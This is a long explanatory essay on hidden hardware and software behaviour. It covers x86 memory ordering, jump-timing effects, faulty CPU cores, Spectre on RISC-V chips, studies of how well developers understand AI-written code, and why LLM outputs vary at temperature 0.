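To find the possible results, a programmer might list the six ways of interleaving the four operations that keep each thread's own order. If A finishes before B starts, A reads 0 and B reads 1. If B finishes before A starts, the results are reversed. In the other four orders, both writes come before both reads, so both threads read 1.

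The two threads cannot both read 0 in any of the six orderings. For A to read 0, A's read must come before B's write, which comes before B's read. For B to read 0, B's read must come before A's write, which comes before A's read. Both conditions cannot hold, because A's read would have to come before itself.

On the x86 processors made by Intel and AMD, both threads can nevertheless read 0. Writing to shared memory is slow, so each core places its writes in a private queue, the store buffer, and continues with its next instruction. If A's write to x and B's write to y are still in these buffers when the threads read, x and y are still 0 in shared memory. A core checks its own buffer whenever it reads, so the delay doesn't change the results of a single-threaded program.

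Some classic methods of sharing data depend on this pattern. For example, before changing an account balance, each thread sets its own flag, then checks the other thread's flag and goes ahead only if it is 0. If both threads read 0, both go ahead, and one deposit may overwrite the other. A programmer can prevent this with a memory fence, an instruction that makes the core empty its store buffer before it reads. A C compiler may also reorder the operations, so the programmer must tell it to keep them in order.

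Reading the manual did not necessarily help. *x86-TSO* (Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues, 2010) reports that Intel's and AMD's prose descriptions of memory ordering were ambiguous and sometimes wrong about the vendors' own chips. A 2007 Intel paper gave principles that ruled out a result which real Intel processors produced. Suppose x and y start at 0. Thread A writes 1 to x, then reads x and y, while thread B writes 2 to y and then 2 to x. A could read 1 from x and 0 from y, and x could still end up as 1. With store buffers, this happens if A reads 1 from its own buffer and 0 from y before B's two writes reach memory, and A's write arrives last.

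Experts have also been too cautious. In 1999, Linux developers discussed whether the kernel could release a lock with an ordinary write instead of a much slower special instruction. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, insisted that this would not work, until an Intel engineer explained that it would.

Sewell and colleagues replaced the prose with a mathematical model that programmers can picture as a simple machine. Each thread has a store buffer, which releases writes to shared memory in the order they entered. A read takes the newest value for its address from the thread's own buffer, or from shared memory if the buffer has none. A fence waits until the buffer is empty. The model settles the Linux question because the write that releases the lock cannot reach memory before the earlier writes the lock protects.

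Real processors can be built differently from this machine, as long as the difference does not affect programs' results. The researchers compared the model with tests on real chips, which could have refuted it but could not prove that every x86 processor obeys it. The model does not apply to ARM processors, whose ordering rules are weaker, so code that was correct on a laptop with an Intel chip may fail on a phone with an ARM chip.

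### The time an instruction takes is known

Timing matters even to programmers who do not care about speed, because it can reveal secrets. If a program compares a password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first difference, an attacker can discover the first letter by finding which guess takes slightly longer to reject. Code that does extra work for each 1 in a secret key also reveals something about the key through its running time.

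Programmers who write cryptographic code therefore try to make its running time independent of the secret. They may balance the two branches of a test so that both run the same number of each kind of instruction. This works only if instructions of the same kind take the same time.

Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026) found in *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* that how long a conditional jump takes can depend on where it is in memory. They timed a loop of two instructions, one that subtracts 1 from a counter and one that jumps back unless the counter has reached zero. They ran it for 200 rounds on an Intel processor at each of 64 positions in memory, one byte apart. At most positions the loop took about 300 clock cycles, but at ten of them it took about 500, or one extra cycle per round.

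The two instructions together are six bytes long, and the loop was slow wherever they straddled the boundary between two 32-byte blocks. At one of the ten slow positions, a 64-byte boundary falls exactly between the two instructions, which prevents the processor from merging them into a single operation as usual. The other nine are slow because of an update that Intel issued in 2019 to its processors' internal control code. Jumps that crossed a 64-byte boundary could make some Intel processors behave unpredictably, so the update stops those processors from caching the decoded form of any jump that crosses or ends on a 32-byte boundary. This changed the timing of programs on machines that people already owned. Intel had explained the change in a short report, which Wilde and colleagues describe as overlooked.

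Ten of the 64 positions, or 15.6%, are slow. In all 23 cryptographic libraries examined, and in nearly all of 320 Ubuntu libraries, roughly that share of the relevant jumps was in slow positions, which is about what one would expect if nobody had paid attention to where the jumps were. Moving them to better positions made the cryptographic libraries 2.15% faster on average, and one of them more than 10% faster. Two AMD processors also ran the loop more slowly near 64-byte boundaries, but for different reasons, so a programmer could not have inferred the cause from the timing alone.

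This matters for security because two balanced branches can take different times if one of them straddles a boundary. Wilde and colleagues used the effect to send up to 16 million bits per second between two processes. The sender in such a covert channel cooperates, so stealing a key from a program that doesn't cooperate may be harder. Many cryptographers already avoid this problem by writing code that never branches on a secret. But they still rely on other instructions taking the same time for all values, and earlier researchers found processors on which multiplication takes longer for some numbers than for others. Speculative execution adds another difficulty, since the processor may briefly run instructions that the program would never have reached. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre, treats high-assurance cryptography as one of the two main areas to protect.

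### Arithmetic is right

Some processors break the promise of correct arithmetic without giving any sign of failure.

In *Cores That Don't Count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues describe such cores at Google and call them mercurial. Usually only one core of a processor is affected, and it may go wrong only for certain operations, at certain temperatures or clock speeds. One core made a consistent mistake in AES, a standard method of encryption. It could recover data it had encrypted itself, but when any other core decrypted that data, the result was gibberish. The faulty core would therefore have passed the obvious test of encrypting something and decrypting it again.

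Engineers at Facebook, now Meta, found another case after files went missing from a database. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that calculated the size of each file before decompressing it, and skipped those with size zero. On one machine, it also skipped some files that were not empty. The engineers eventually traced this to a single core, which calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. For 1.1^52, it gave the correct result, 142.

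These faults can make a core repeat the same mistake, unlike the stray bit flips that cosmic rays cause. They are rare. Google reported a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines, and Facebook found hundreds of faulty processors in tests on hundreds of thousands of machines. *How Meta Keeps Its AI Hardware Reliable* (2025) puts the rate for modern AI chips at about one faulty device in a thousand. These counts depend on the companies' tests and leave out cores whose errors nobody has noticed.

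If one chip in a thousand is faulty, the owner of a single computer can reasonably assume that it calculates correctly, but the operator of a cluster with 16,000 chips should expect about 16 faulty ones. If the faults are independent, the chance that the cluster has no faulty chips is 0.999^16,000, or about one in nine million. Large operators therefore test their machines regularly, and they can compare results from different cores for important calculations.

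### Did C make processors this complex?

David Chisnall blames much of this complexity on an attempt to please C programmers in *C Is Not a Low-Level Language* (2018), the essay that Ts'o answered. He starts with the PDP-11, an early computer on which C was widely used. It ran one instruction after another and had a flat memory, and each C expression corresponded to one or two of its instructions, so C programmers could correctly believe that their code was close to the hardware. Chisnall argues that processors became very different inside, but designers kept making them look like fast PDP-11s so that programmers could go on believing their code was close to the hardware.

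He notes that a modern Intel processor can have up to 180 instructions in progress at once. C code contains a branch about every seven instructions, so to find that much work in a single thread, the processor must guess the results of about 25 branches ahead. Even if each guess is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 25 will be right only 78% of the time (0.99^25). When a guess is wrong, the processor discards work, and Spectre exploits this discarded work.

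Graphics processors are fast without most of this machinery, because their programmers divide the work into many parallel threads. Chisnall thinks a processor designed purely for speed would also run many threads, operate on many numbers at once and have simpler memory. He concedes that it would probably fail commercially, because it would run C code badly and so much C code exists.

His account of the cause fits the chronology poorly. The CDC 6600, a 1964 computer built with Fortran in mind, already worked on several instructions at once, and in 1967 IBM's System/360 Model 91 was preparing instructions beyond undecided branches. Both machines predate C, which dates from the 1970s and became popular later. Colleagues of C's designers soon moved it to machines very unlike the PDP-11, and programmers now write most code for graphics processors in dialects of C. Processor designers could have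 adopted speculation for the simpler reason that it makes existing programs run faster, whatever programmers believe about the hardware.

Parallel programming is not always an alternative either. If a tenth of a program's work has to be done in sequence, the program can run at most ten times faster, even with unlimited processors. Chisnall calls the difficulty of parallel programming a myth, and points out that programmers in the language Erlang routinely use thousands of parallel components. This shows that some problems divide well and that a suitable language helps, but work that has to be done in sequence still limits the speedup.

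A weaker version of his argument survives these objections. Programs in C, Fortran and most other languages become sequences of instructions, and customers want to keep running the programs they have. To make these programs faster, designers build processors that overlap instructions and guess which will come next, but still make them appear to run in order. This explains, without blaming C in particular, why so much of the processor is hidden from programmers.

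### How outsiders find out what a chip does

RISC-V offers a partial test of whether old code is to blame, because this new instruction set had little old software to support when the Spectre attacks appeared. It is open, so anyone may use it to design a processor. In January 2018, RISC-V International (2018), the organisation that promotes it, said that "no announced RISC-V silicon is susceptible" to Spectre or the related attack Meltdown. It saw a historic opportunity for the RISC-V community to get security right from the start.

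This was reasonable at the time. SiFive, which designs RISC-V processors, explained that its cores did not let speculative memory accesses change the data cache. Without that change, the attacker in the example above would have nothing to measure. But companies later built faster RISC-V chips that run instructions out of order and speculate much as Intel's do. In August 2026, *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* reported tests of all three out-of-order RISC-V processors on the market, SiFive's P550 and T-Head's XuanTie C910 and C920. All three were vulnerable to Spectre attacks. On the C910, the researchers read arbitrary kernel memory at 338 bytes per second, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips*.

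On its page, last changed in December 2025, RISC-V International still says the 2018 statement "remains accurate today." That may be true of the chips announced by January 2018, but anyone who applied it to chips on sale in 2025 would have been misled. Because RISC-V chips were believed to be too simple to be vulnerable, compilers, operating systems and applications largely lacked defences. Linux developers have begun to add them. Phoronix's *Linux Lands Safeguard For RISC-V Against Another Microarchitectural Attack Vector* describes one change, which forces a number supplied by the user back into the permitted range after the bounds check, as Linux already did on x86 and ARM.

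RISC-V has no dedicated instruction for stopping speculation, so as a stopgap the researchers measured which existing instructions happen to stop it on these chips. An instruction that works on one chip may not work on another. On the C910, the memory fence `fence w,w` did not suppress the traces that speculation leaves in the cache, but later tests found that it weakened them on the P550. The instruction set specifies how this fence orders writes to memory, not how it affects speculation. A programmer who uses it against Spectre therefore relies on behaviour that another chip may not share.

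An open instruction set such as RISC-V does not settle such questions either, because a company can implement it with a secret design. T-Head has published the design of a version of the C910, but most fast RISC-V cores have no public source code. Researchers therefore write small programs, time them and infer what the circuits are doing. This is slow, and different experimenters may disagree. One group concluded that the branch predictor in an Intel Haswell processor used the lowest 30 bits of an instruction's address to look up its predictions, while Kocher and colleagues found that 20 were enough.

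*ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) automated this work with a language model in five roles: designing experiments, reviewing them, writing the test programs, diagnosing failures and interpreting the measurements. In one experiment, the system had to find the size of a processor's return address stack, which stores where the program should continue after each function call. It wrote functions that call each other to increasing depths and timed the returns, which become slower once the calls go deeper than the stack can record. On two simulated processors, the slowdown appeared at depths of about 7.65 and 15.75, from which the system correctly inferred stacks of 8 and 16 entries.

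The system almost reached a wrong conclusion in another experiment, which tested whether a simulated processor prefetches data (loads it into the cache before the program requests it). Reading memory in sequence took about 7 cycles per cache line, and reading it in shuffled order took about 16. Without an extra checking step, the system repeated these measurements with variations and concluded that the processor was prefetching, but the researchers had switched prefetching off. Repetition could not reveal the error because the difference in speed had another cause that was present every time.

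The checking step requires the system to register in advance which measurements would distinguish the rival explanations. One of these measurements was whether a line that the program had never read was already in the cache, as it should often be if the processor prefetches. The line was there in only 3 of 200 trials after sequential reading and 2 of 200 after shuffled reading, so the system correctly reported that it had detected no prefetching.

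To measure accuracy, the researchers needed processors whose properties they already knew, much as neuroscientists once tried their methods on the thoroughly documented 6502 chip. The system made five attempts at each of 16 questions about the C910, and 65 of the 80 attempts (81%) gave the right answer. It answered 15 of the questions correctly at least once, but that figure overstates its reliability, since someone who does not know the answer cannot tell which of the five attempts to believe. It failed all five times to determine how many instructions the C910 can run speculatively before it detects a wrong guess, a number that matters a great deal for judging an attack.

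The system then examined the P550, a commercial chip, and reached conclusions on 23 of 26 questions, some of them partial. For example, it found strong evidence of prefetching. After a program read memory in order, a line it had not yet requested was already in the cache about 77% of the time, compared with 4% after shuffled reading. Lyu and colleagues had no reference answers for the P550, so they could not score the 23 conclusions. If the system was about as reliable there as on the C910, several of them are probably wrong. Only SiFive's engineers could immediately tell which ones.

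## How well do developers understand large programs and code that an AI wrote?

SiFive's engineers can answer questions about the P550 because they designed it. The programmers who wrote a program have the same advantage over others who work on it, at least until they leave or forget. In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur called this knowledge of a program a theory. He considered it the main thing programmers produce, and treated code and documents as by-products.

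Naur used "theory" to mean an ability more than a set of statements. Programmers who have it can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with and why each piece is the way it is. They can also see how to fit an unplanned change into the program. Naur did not think documents could fully pass on this ability.

In one of his examples, a team wanted to extend a compiler that another team had written. They had the annotated code, extensive design notes and the original team's advice. Still, several of their proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had, and would have added patches that spoiled its simple design. The original team saw this at once and suggested changes that fitted the existing structure. Years later, other programmers had extended the compiler without such guidance. The original structure was still visible in the code, but their additions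 had made it useless.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and gives useful results. He advised a new team to rewrite such a program from scratch rather than try to revive it. He drew this strong conclusion from only a couple of cases. Programmers do take over software whose original developers have left, and some manage well, so it is easier to defend the weaker claim that taking over such a program requires a lot of work.

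Field studies suggest that understanding programs takes developers a lot of effort. In *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) watched 17 developers at a large software company for 90 minutes each and noted what they tried to find out. The questions the developers most often had to put off included why code was written in a particular way and what a program was supposed to do, often because only an unavailable colleague knew the answer. In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia and colleagues (2018) recorded what 78 professional developers did in their editors, browsers and other tools over 3,148 working hours. From this activity, they estimated that the developers spent about 58% of their time working out how programs behaved.

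### Searching for planted errors

Someone who writes a function has to decide what each line does, and doing so builds part of the theory Naur described. A programmer who gets the function from a language model can skip most of those decisions. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how this affects understanding among 35 students, academics and professional developers.

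Each participant received three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They solved one alone and one with a chat model, and for the third they only read the description. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, so nobody would study the code unusually hard.

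The researchers then planted errors, for example by changing a plus to a minus or shifting a limit by one. Participants had to find four errors in each of the two programs they had produced, and five in a finished program for the third task.

| | Self-written | Chat-generated | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
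| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of found errors that participants said they remembered | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

Participants were about 20% faster on self-written code than on generated code, and found about 11% more errors (88.5 versus 80). They did far worse on unseen code. Adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the time to find each error was 32.5 seconds in self-written code, 41.6 in generated code and 87.2 in unseen code. Two of the three unseen programs also came from a language model, so the large gap between generated and unseen code mostly reflects having worked with a program before, whoever wrote it. People evidently learn something about a program by writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them in.

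The smaller gap, between self-written and generated code, is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved per error runs from about 1% to 38%. Much of the gap may also come from remembering the text. On the averages in the table, participants found about 2.1 of the four errors in self-written code by remembering the original, and 1.4 in other ways. In generated code, they found 1.1 by remembering and 2.1 in other ways. People who remember a line don't need to reason about it, so the lower count for other ways in self-written code does not show that they reasoned worse about it. But it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain after a year, when the participants had forgotten the wording. Oertel and colleagues concede that they may partly have measured recall, but argue that maintainers need recall as well as comprehension.

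On tasks this small, using the chat model saved participants about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching. But they missed 20% of the errors in generated code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and an error left in a real invoice program can take more than ten minutes to deal with. They didn't make up for their weaker understanding with more checking. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they tested the two programs, and ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially.

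### Agents, and learning a new tool

Coding agents edit files themselves, while a chat model's user still has to copy the code into place. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 students to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt nearly all of their code. Afterwards, all the students answered 12 questions about their own programs from memory, seeing only the snippets that the researchers showed them.

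In one kind of question, students saw two snippets that did the same thing and had to pick the one from their program. Agent users scored 59% and chatbot users 96%, while guessing would give 50%. When students had to explain the purpose of a piece of their code, agent users scored 63% and chatbot users 86%. But the groups did about equally well at predicting how a given code change would affect the website, with agent users scoring 74% and chatbot users 75%.

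The first of these results matters least, because a maintainer can look up the wording of a line. Predicting the effect of a change is closer to what Naur meant by having a theory of a program, and agent users were not detectably worse at it. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the prediction questions were too easy, or that agent users understood the website's behaviour without understanding its code. The gap in knowing what functions are for matters more, since someone who does not know a function's purpose will have trouble deciding whether to change it.

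The students then had to add features, such as a reset button and a new way to win, using only the restricted chatbot. Those who had used the agent did about as well as the others. The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that this was because they had better code to start from but understood it less well, and the two effects offset each other. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on correlations among the students. The researchers also chose an unusually unhelpful chatbot for the comparison, because students told to use no AI might have used AI anyway. The gap might be smaller if the comparison were with an ordinary chat model.

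Understanding one's own program differs from learning a skill that carries over to other programs. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested skill learning. In the study, 52 developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several activities at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could produce complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

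According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The group with the assistant finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people in the group with the assistant spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to it.

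Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six patterns of use, whose average scores ranged from 24% to 86%. Participants who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, scored well, while those who had the assistant write everything scored poorly but finished sooner. Each average depends on only a handful of people, since about 26 were spread over the six patterns. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the patterns themselves may not have caused the differences in scores.

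### Why the experiments differ

Two smaller experiments had less clear results. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), 15 participants worked on an existing code base with and without the assistant GitHub Copilot. They were faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but the researchers detected no gain in comprehension. According to a summary by Oertel and colleagues, Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) studied 21 people and found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. But participants who let the AI steer them did well only as long as they had it. Experiments this small can easily miss a difference as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found, so these two are weak evidence that no such difference exists.

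The experiments also measured different abilities. Recognising a snippet, finding a fault, knowing a library and predicting a change are separate skills, and an AI tool could affect one without affecting the others. The tools differed too. Somebody who copies code from a chat window at least has to work out where it goes, while somebody using an agent can accept changes to several files with one click.

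Within the experiments, people who relied more on the tool also tended to do worse. Oertel and colleagues measured how many lines of the final program came from the model and how much of the task description participants had copied into their prompts. Both were associated with slower searching, especially together. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who approved the agent's changes file by file scored 78% on the comprehension questions, while those who kept prompting, which accepted the changes automatically, scored about 62%. But the students who approved changes file by file had also done better on a web programming quiz before they started. People who understand less may rely more on the tool, so these associations do not show that changing someone's habits would raise their score.

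The programs were all small. Each of Oertel's tasks needed a single Java method, and the main file of the game made by an agent user had about 125 lines. Three of Oertel's participants saw little or no difference in understanding at this size but expected one in bigger programs. That seems likely, because a person can reread 125 lines in a few minutes and work out whatever they hadn't understood. Nobody has yet published a comparable experiment on a program that takes weeks to read.

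The models in these studies were also well behind the ones developers now use. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Oertel and colleagues used a model small enough to host themselves. With a stronger model, users could understand less of the code, since they would have fewer faults to fix and so less reason to read it. They could also understand more of it, if the model wrote code closer to what they expected.

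*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) describes a combined analysis of studies on generative AI in science and engineering teaching. The studies differed so much that the expected result of a new one ranged from harm to benefit. The average effect was positive, but after correcting for the tendency to publish favourable results, the analysis favoured no overall effect in either direction. An average effect of AI on programmers' understanding would probably be no more useful. The experiments on code comprehension support the narrower claim that people usually understand code they generated with AI less well than code they wrote, but better than code they have never seen, and that those who hand over the most work to the AI understand the least.

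### Comprehension debt

Programmers have begun to call the missing understanding comprehension debt. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) defines it as the growing gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to know to maintain it. It is called debt because the team saves time now but has to spend it later, when it must change or repair the code. The gap can grow even when the code is good and passes all its tests, because the gap is in what the developers know.

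Ahmad analysed 621 diary entries by 207 Swedish undergraduates, who spent eight weeks building apps in teams. Some students pasted in code they did not understand. Others received code that didn't fit their project, because the model had been given only a fragment of the project, and they didn't know enough to adapt the code. Some stopped reading documentation, or missed wrong answers because they didn't know enough to check them. One student who went back to change generated code had trouble with even the simplest syntax of the language. Another avoided the problem by rewriting the AI's code and making sure it was clear before using it.

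These are students' own accounts. Ahmad did not test what the students understood, and the diaries cannot show how often the debt caused trouble, or whether students without AI would have had less. They do show how the debt can arise. For example, people turn to the AI because they lack knowledge, and then need that knowledge to check its answers.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system over time. No single developer has to understand the whole system. Each maintainer of the Linux kernel, for example, looks after a part of it. A team runs into trouble when it needs to change a part that nobody knows, or when its members no longer know whom to ask.

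Storey saw this in a course where student teams were building software products quickly with AI. In the eighth week, one team got stuck because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. Its members blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. They had not written down their reasons either, a separate problem she calls intent debt. She suggests, among other remedies, sessions in which developers explain code they did not write. She warns against having an AI generate explanations that nobody absorbs, because the team will then appear to understand more than it does.

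One stalled team is a single case, and student projects also stalled before AI. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, articles and discussions in which software professionals describe similar trouble, including harder debugging and knowledge scattered across a team. But the sources were found by searching for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", which mostly people with the problem would use. Storey co-wrote the review, and many of the accounts respond to a post of hers. The review is useful for learning what professionals worry about and what they try, but it was not meant to estimate how common the problem is and provides little evidence about that.

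Storey also worries that people can't see the debt they have. The experiments give some reason to doubt this. Oertel's participants who said they understood their code better found errors faster, and the students in Balepur's experiment could predict their own results to some extent. People may judge their understanding of a program they have just worked on more accurately than their understanding of a zipper, which they overestimate because of the illusion of explanatory depth. Even so, of the 33 participants who rated their understanding in Oertel's study, 18 gave the same score to the code they wrote themselves and the generated code.

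### More code than people review

In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, described using AI to port it, a job of 535,496 lines that took 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. Someone who could read and understand 400 lines an hour would need about 167 eight-hour days to read them all. A port is easier to understand than new software, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and someone who knows the old design will recognise much of the new code. But this doesn't mean that anyone has a theory of the new code in Naur's sense.

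Teams normally spread knowledge of new code through review. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined review at a company with a "2x mandate", in effect an instruction to double output with AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. A typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, so the company kept up by letting more changes skip human review.

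Quality did not fall, as far as the study measured it. Developers with the level of AI use typical of April 2026 submitted 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many that undid an earlier change. Across the company, the share of pull requests that were reversals fell slightly. This is the best evidence so far that a company can review less without obvious damage. But counting reversals misses faults that nobody noticed or that developers fixed without undoing the change, nor does it measure whether anyone will be able to change the code in two years.

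When people at the company did review AI-written pull requests, they wrote about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to approve them than they did with other changes of similar size by the same developer. This may be because the AI-written ones were more complicated.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the accepted pull requests that people had written with AI had no review or comment from anyone but their author. Projects accepted these pull requests faster, and with less scrutiny, from developers who had written little of the existing code than from core members, but when contributions were written without AI, core members had the shorter wait.

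### Handing maintenance back to the AI

Some developers think programmers should stop trying to understand the code. An OpenAI developer who writes as roon expects many colleagues in the industry to admit soon that they no longer fully understand what they submit. The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"* reports that he expects the resulting failures to be harder to debug than usual, but thinks someone will still fix them eventually.

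In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents at 12 organisations and surveyed another 80. The interviewees described code entering their systems faster than anyone could review it. One response is what the researchers call regenerative software, in which the team keeps the specifications, the tests and the tools for running them, and has an AI rebuild the code whenever it needs a new version. The team then doesn't have to understand the old code, because nobody will repair it by hand.

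There are good reasons to think that developers don't need to understand all the code an AI writes. Programmers have always depended on code they have not read, and most never look at what their compiler produces. Naur himself recommended rewriting a dead program, one whose original team has disbanded, from scratch. That took a lot of work in 1985 but now often takes little. Storey suggests that a team have an agent rebuild a feature to regain its understanding. Tavantzis and colleagues count a gap in understanding as debt only in relation to work that somebody must do, so a team that never itself has to change or explain the code may have no such debt.

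The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks, because the C standard defines the results that a compiler must preserve, apart from undefined behaviour. A request in English leaves most of a program's behaviour open. When an AI rebuilds a program from its specification and tests, it can change any behaviour they do not cover, and by Hyrum's law, users of a popular program will depend on some of that behaviour. Careful programmers who know the old code might notice a change to the order of a list or the wording of an error message before they make it, but a team that has thrown the code away will learn of the change from users.

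The plan also moves the need for understanding to the specification and the tests, because somebody has to know whether they are right. The interviewees in Lyu and colleagues' study warned that teams come to treat tests as the standard of correctness just because they exist. Naur's new team would at least have gained a theory by writing the program again, but a team that has an AI rewrite it may not. If the AI then fails to repair a fault, the team has to start with little more knowledge than an outsider. Six of Oertel's participants described this on a small scale. They pasted in error messages and got new code that also failed, and they understood the problem no better than before. Stronger models will get stuck less often, but the faults that stop them will probably be harder.

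These objections matter little for a small tool that someone can test fully and replace in an afternoon, but much more for a payment system with thousands of users, where a wrong result may go unnoticed for months. Eleven of Oertel's participants made a similar distinction and were more comfortable leaving tasks to the AI if they were uncritical, simple or easy to check. But a program can become critical without any change to its code, for example when a prototype acquires paying customers, and by then its developers may have no one left to ask why it works the way it does.

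## Why can a language model answer the same question differently?

The language models that write code also depend on software that few of their users have read, including a server that collects requests, a compiler and ready-made mathematical routines, and on a graphics processor (GPU). A model set to "temperature 0" may give dozens of different answers to the same question, although people commonly assume that this software and hardware will always produce the same one.

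### From scores to words

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

exp(z_i / T) ÷ (the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j).

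The software then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model calculates new scores for the longer text.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy model of a customer-support agent with only four tokens. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give these probabilities:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
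| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The software normally draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so answers vary by design. A lower temperature makes the top token more likely. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs usually take the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random.

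Given the same text and parameters, a language model should compute the same scores, and so have the same top token at every step. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) states that generating a token at temperature 0 "is, or should be, deterministic."

### The usual explanation

Many engineers explain the variation by how computers round. Floating-point numbers, the usual format for fractions and very large values, keep only a fixed number of significant digits. The order of additions can therefore change the result:

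```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20  =  0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)  =  0.1
```

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, the 0.1 is too small to change such a large number, so rounding removes it. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains.

A GPU has many cores working in parallel. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, using an operation called an atomic add, the order of the additions depends on which cores finish first. The total, and therefore the scores, could then differ slightly from run to run.

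*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tests this explanation with a few lines of code. The code multiplies the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times and compares the results. The multiplication uses rounded numbers and many cores, yet every result is identical to the last bit.

A language model normally needs no atomic adds to produce its scores. The usual routines divide each sum among the cores in a fixed way and combine the parts in a fixed order, with little loss of speed.

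### Other people's requests

Servers process many requests together in a batch because this uses a GPU more efficiently. The batch size affects how the routines divide the work. With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. With a small one, that would leave some cores idle, so a routine may split each sum among several cores.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. A single core adding from left to right first gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the next two 4s, so the total is 1,000. If two cores add two numbers each, the first gets 1,000 after rounding and the second gets 8. Those add up to 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Each method gives the same total every time, but the two totals differ.

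The total a user gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches, but each user sends only one of those requests and cannot see or control the rest. Most fast routines are not batch-invariant, meaning that their result for one request can depend on the others in the batch.

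He's post shows this by multiplying one row of numbers alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The results differ by as much as 1,669. The difference is larger than usual because the example adds thousands of products, many close to a million in size, that largely cancel out.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested the explanation on several models and types of GPU. With the hardware, software and batch size fixed, repeated runs matched exactly. Changing the number of other requests often changed the result, but changing their content never did, so the effect does not reveal what other users wrote. The usual explanation did hold for some models with parameters compressed to whole numbers, which used a routine with atomic adds and gave varying results even under fixed conditions.

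### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at the physicist's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Rounding matters at such points because two tokens have nearly the same score. If the scores are 2.5001 and 2.5000, a change in the fourth decimal place can reverse their order. The model then continues from different text, so later tokens can change even without another near-tie.

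In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern with a smaller model. They ran each request alone and then again alongside other traffic. The two outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but for most requests hardly any tokens matched immediately after it.

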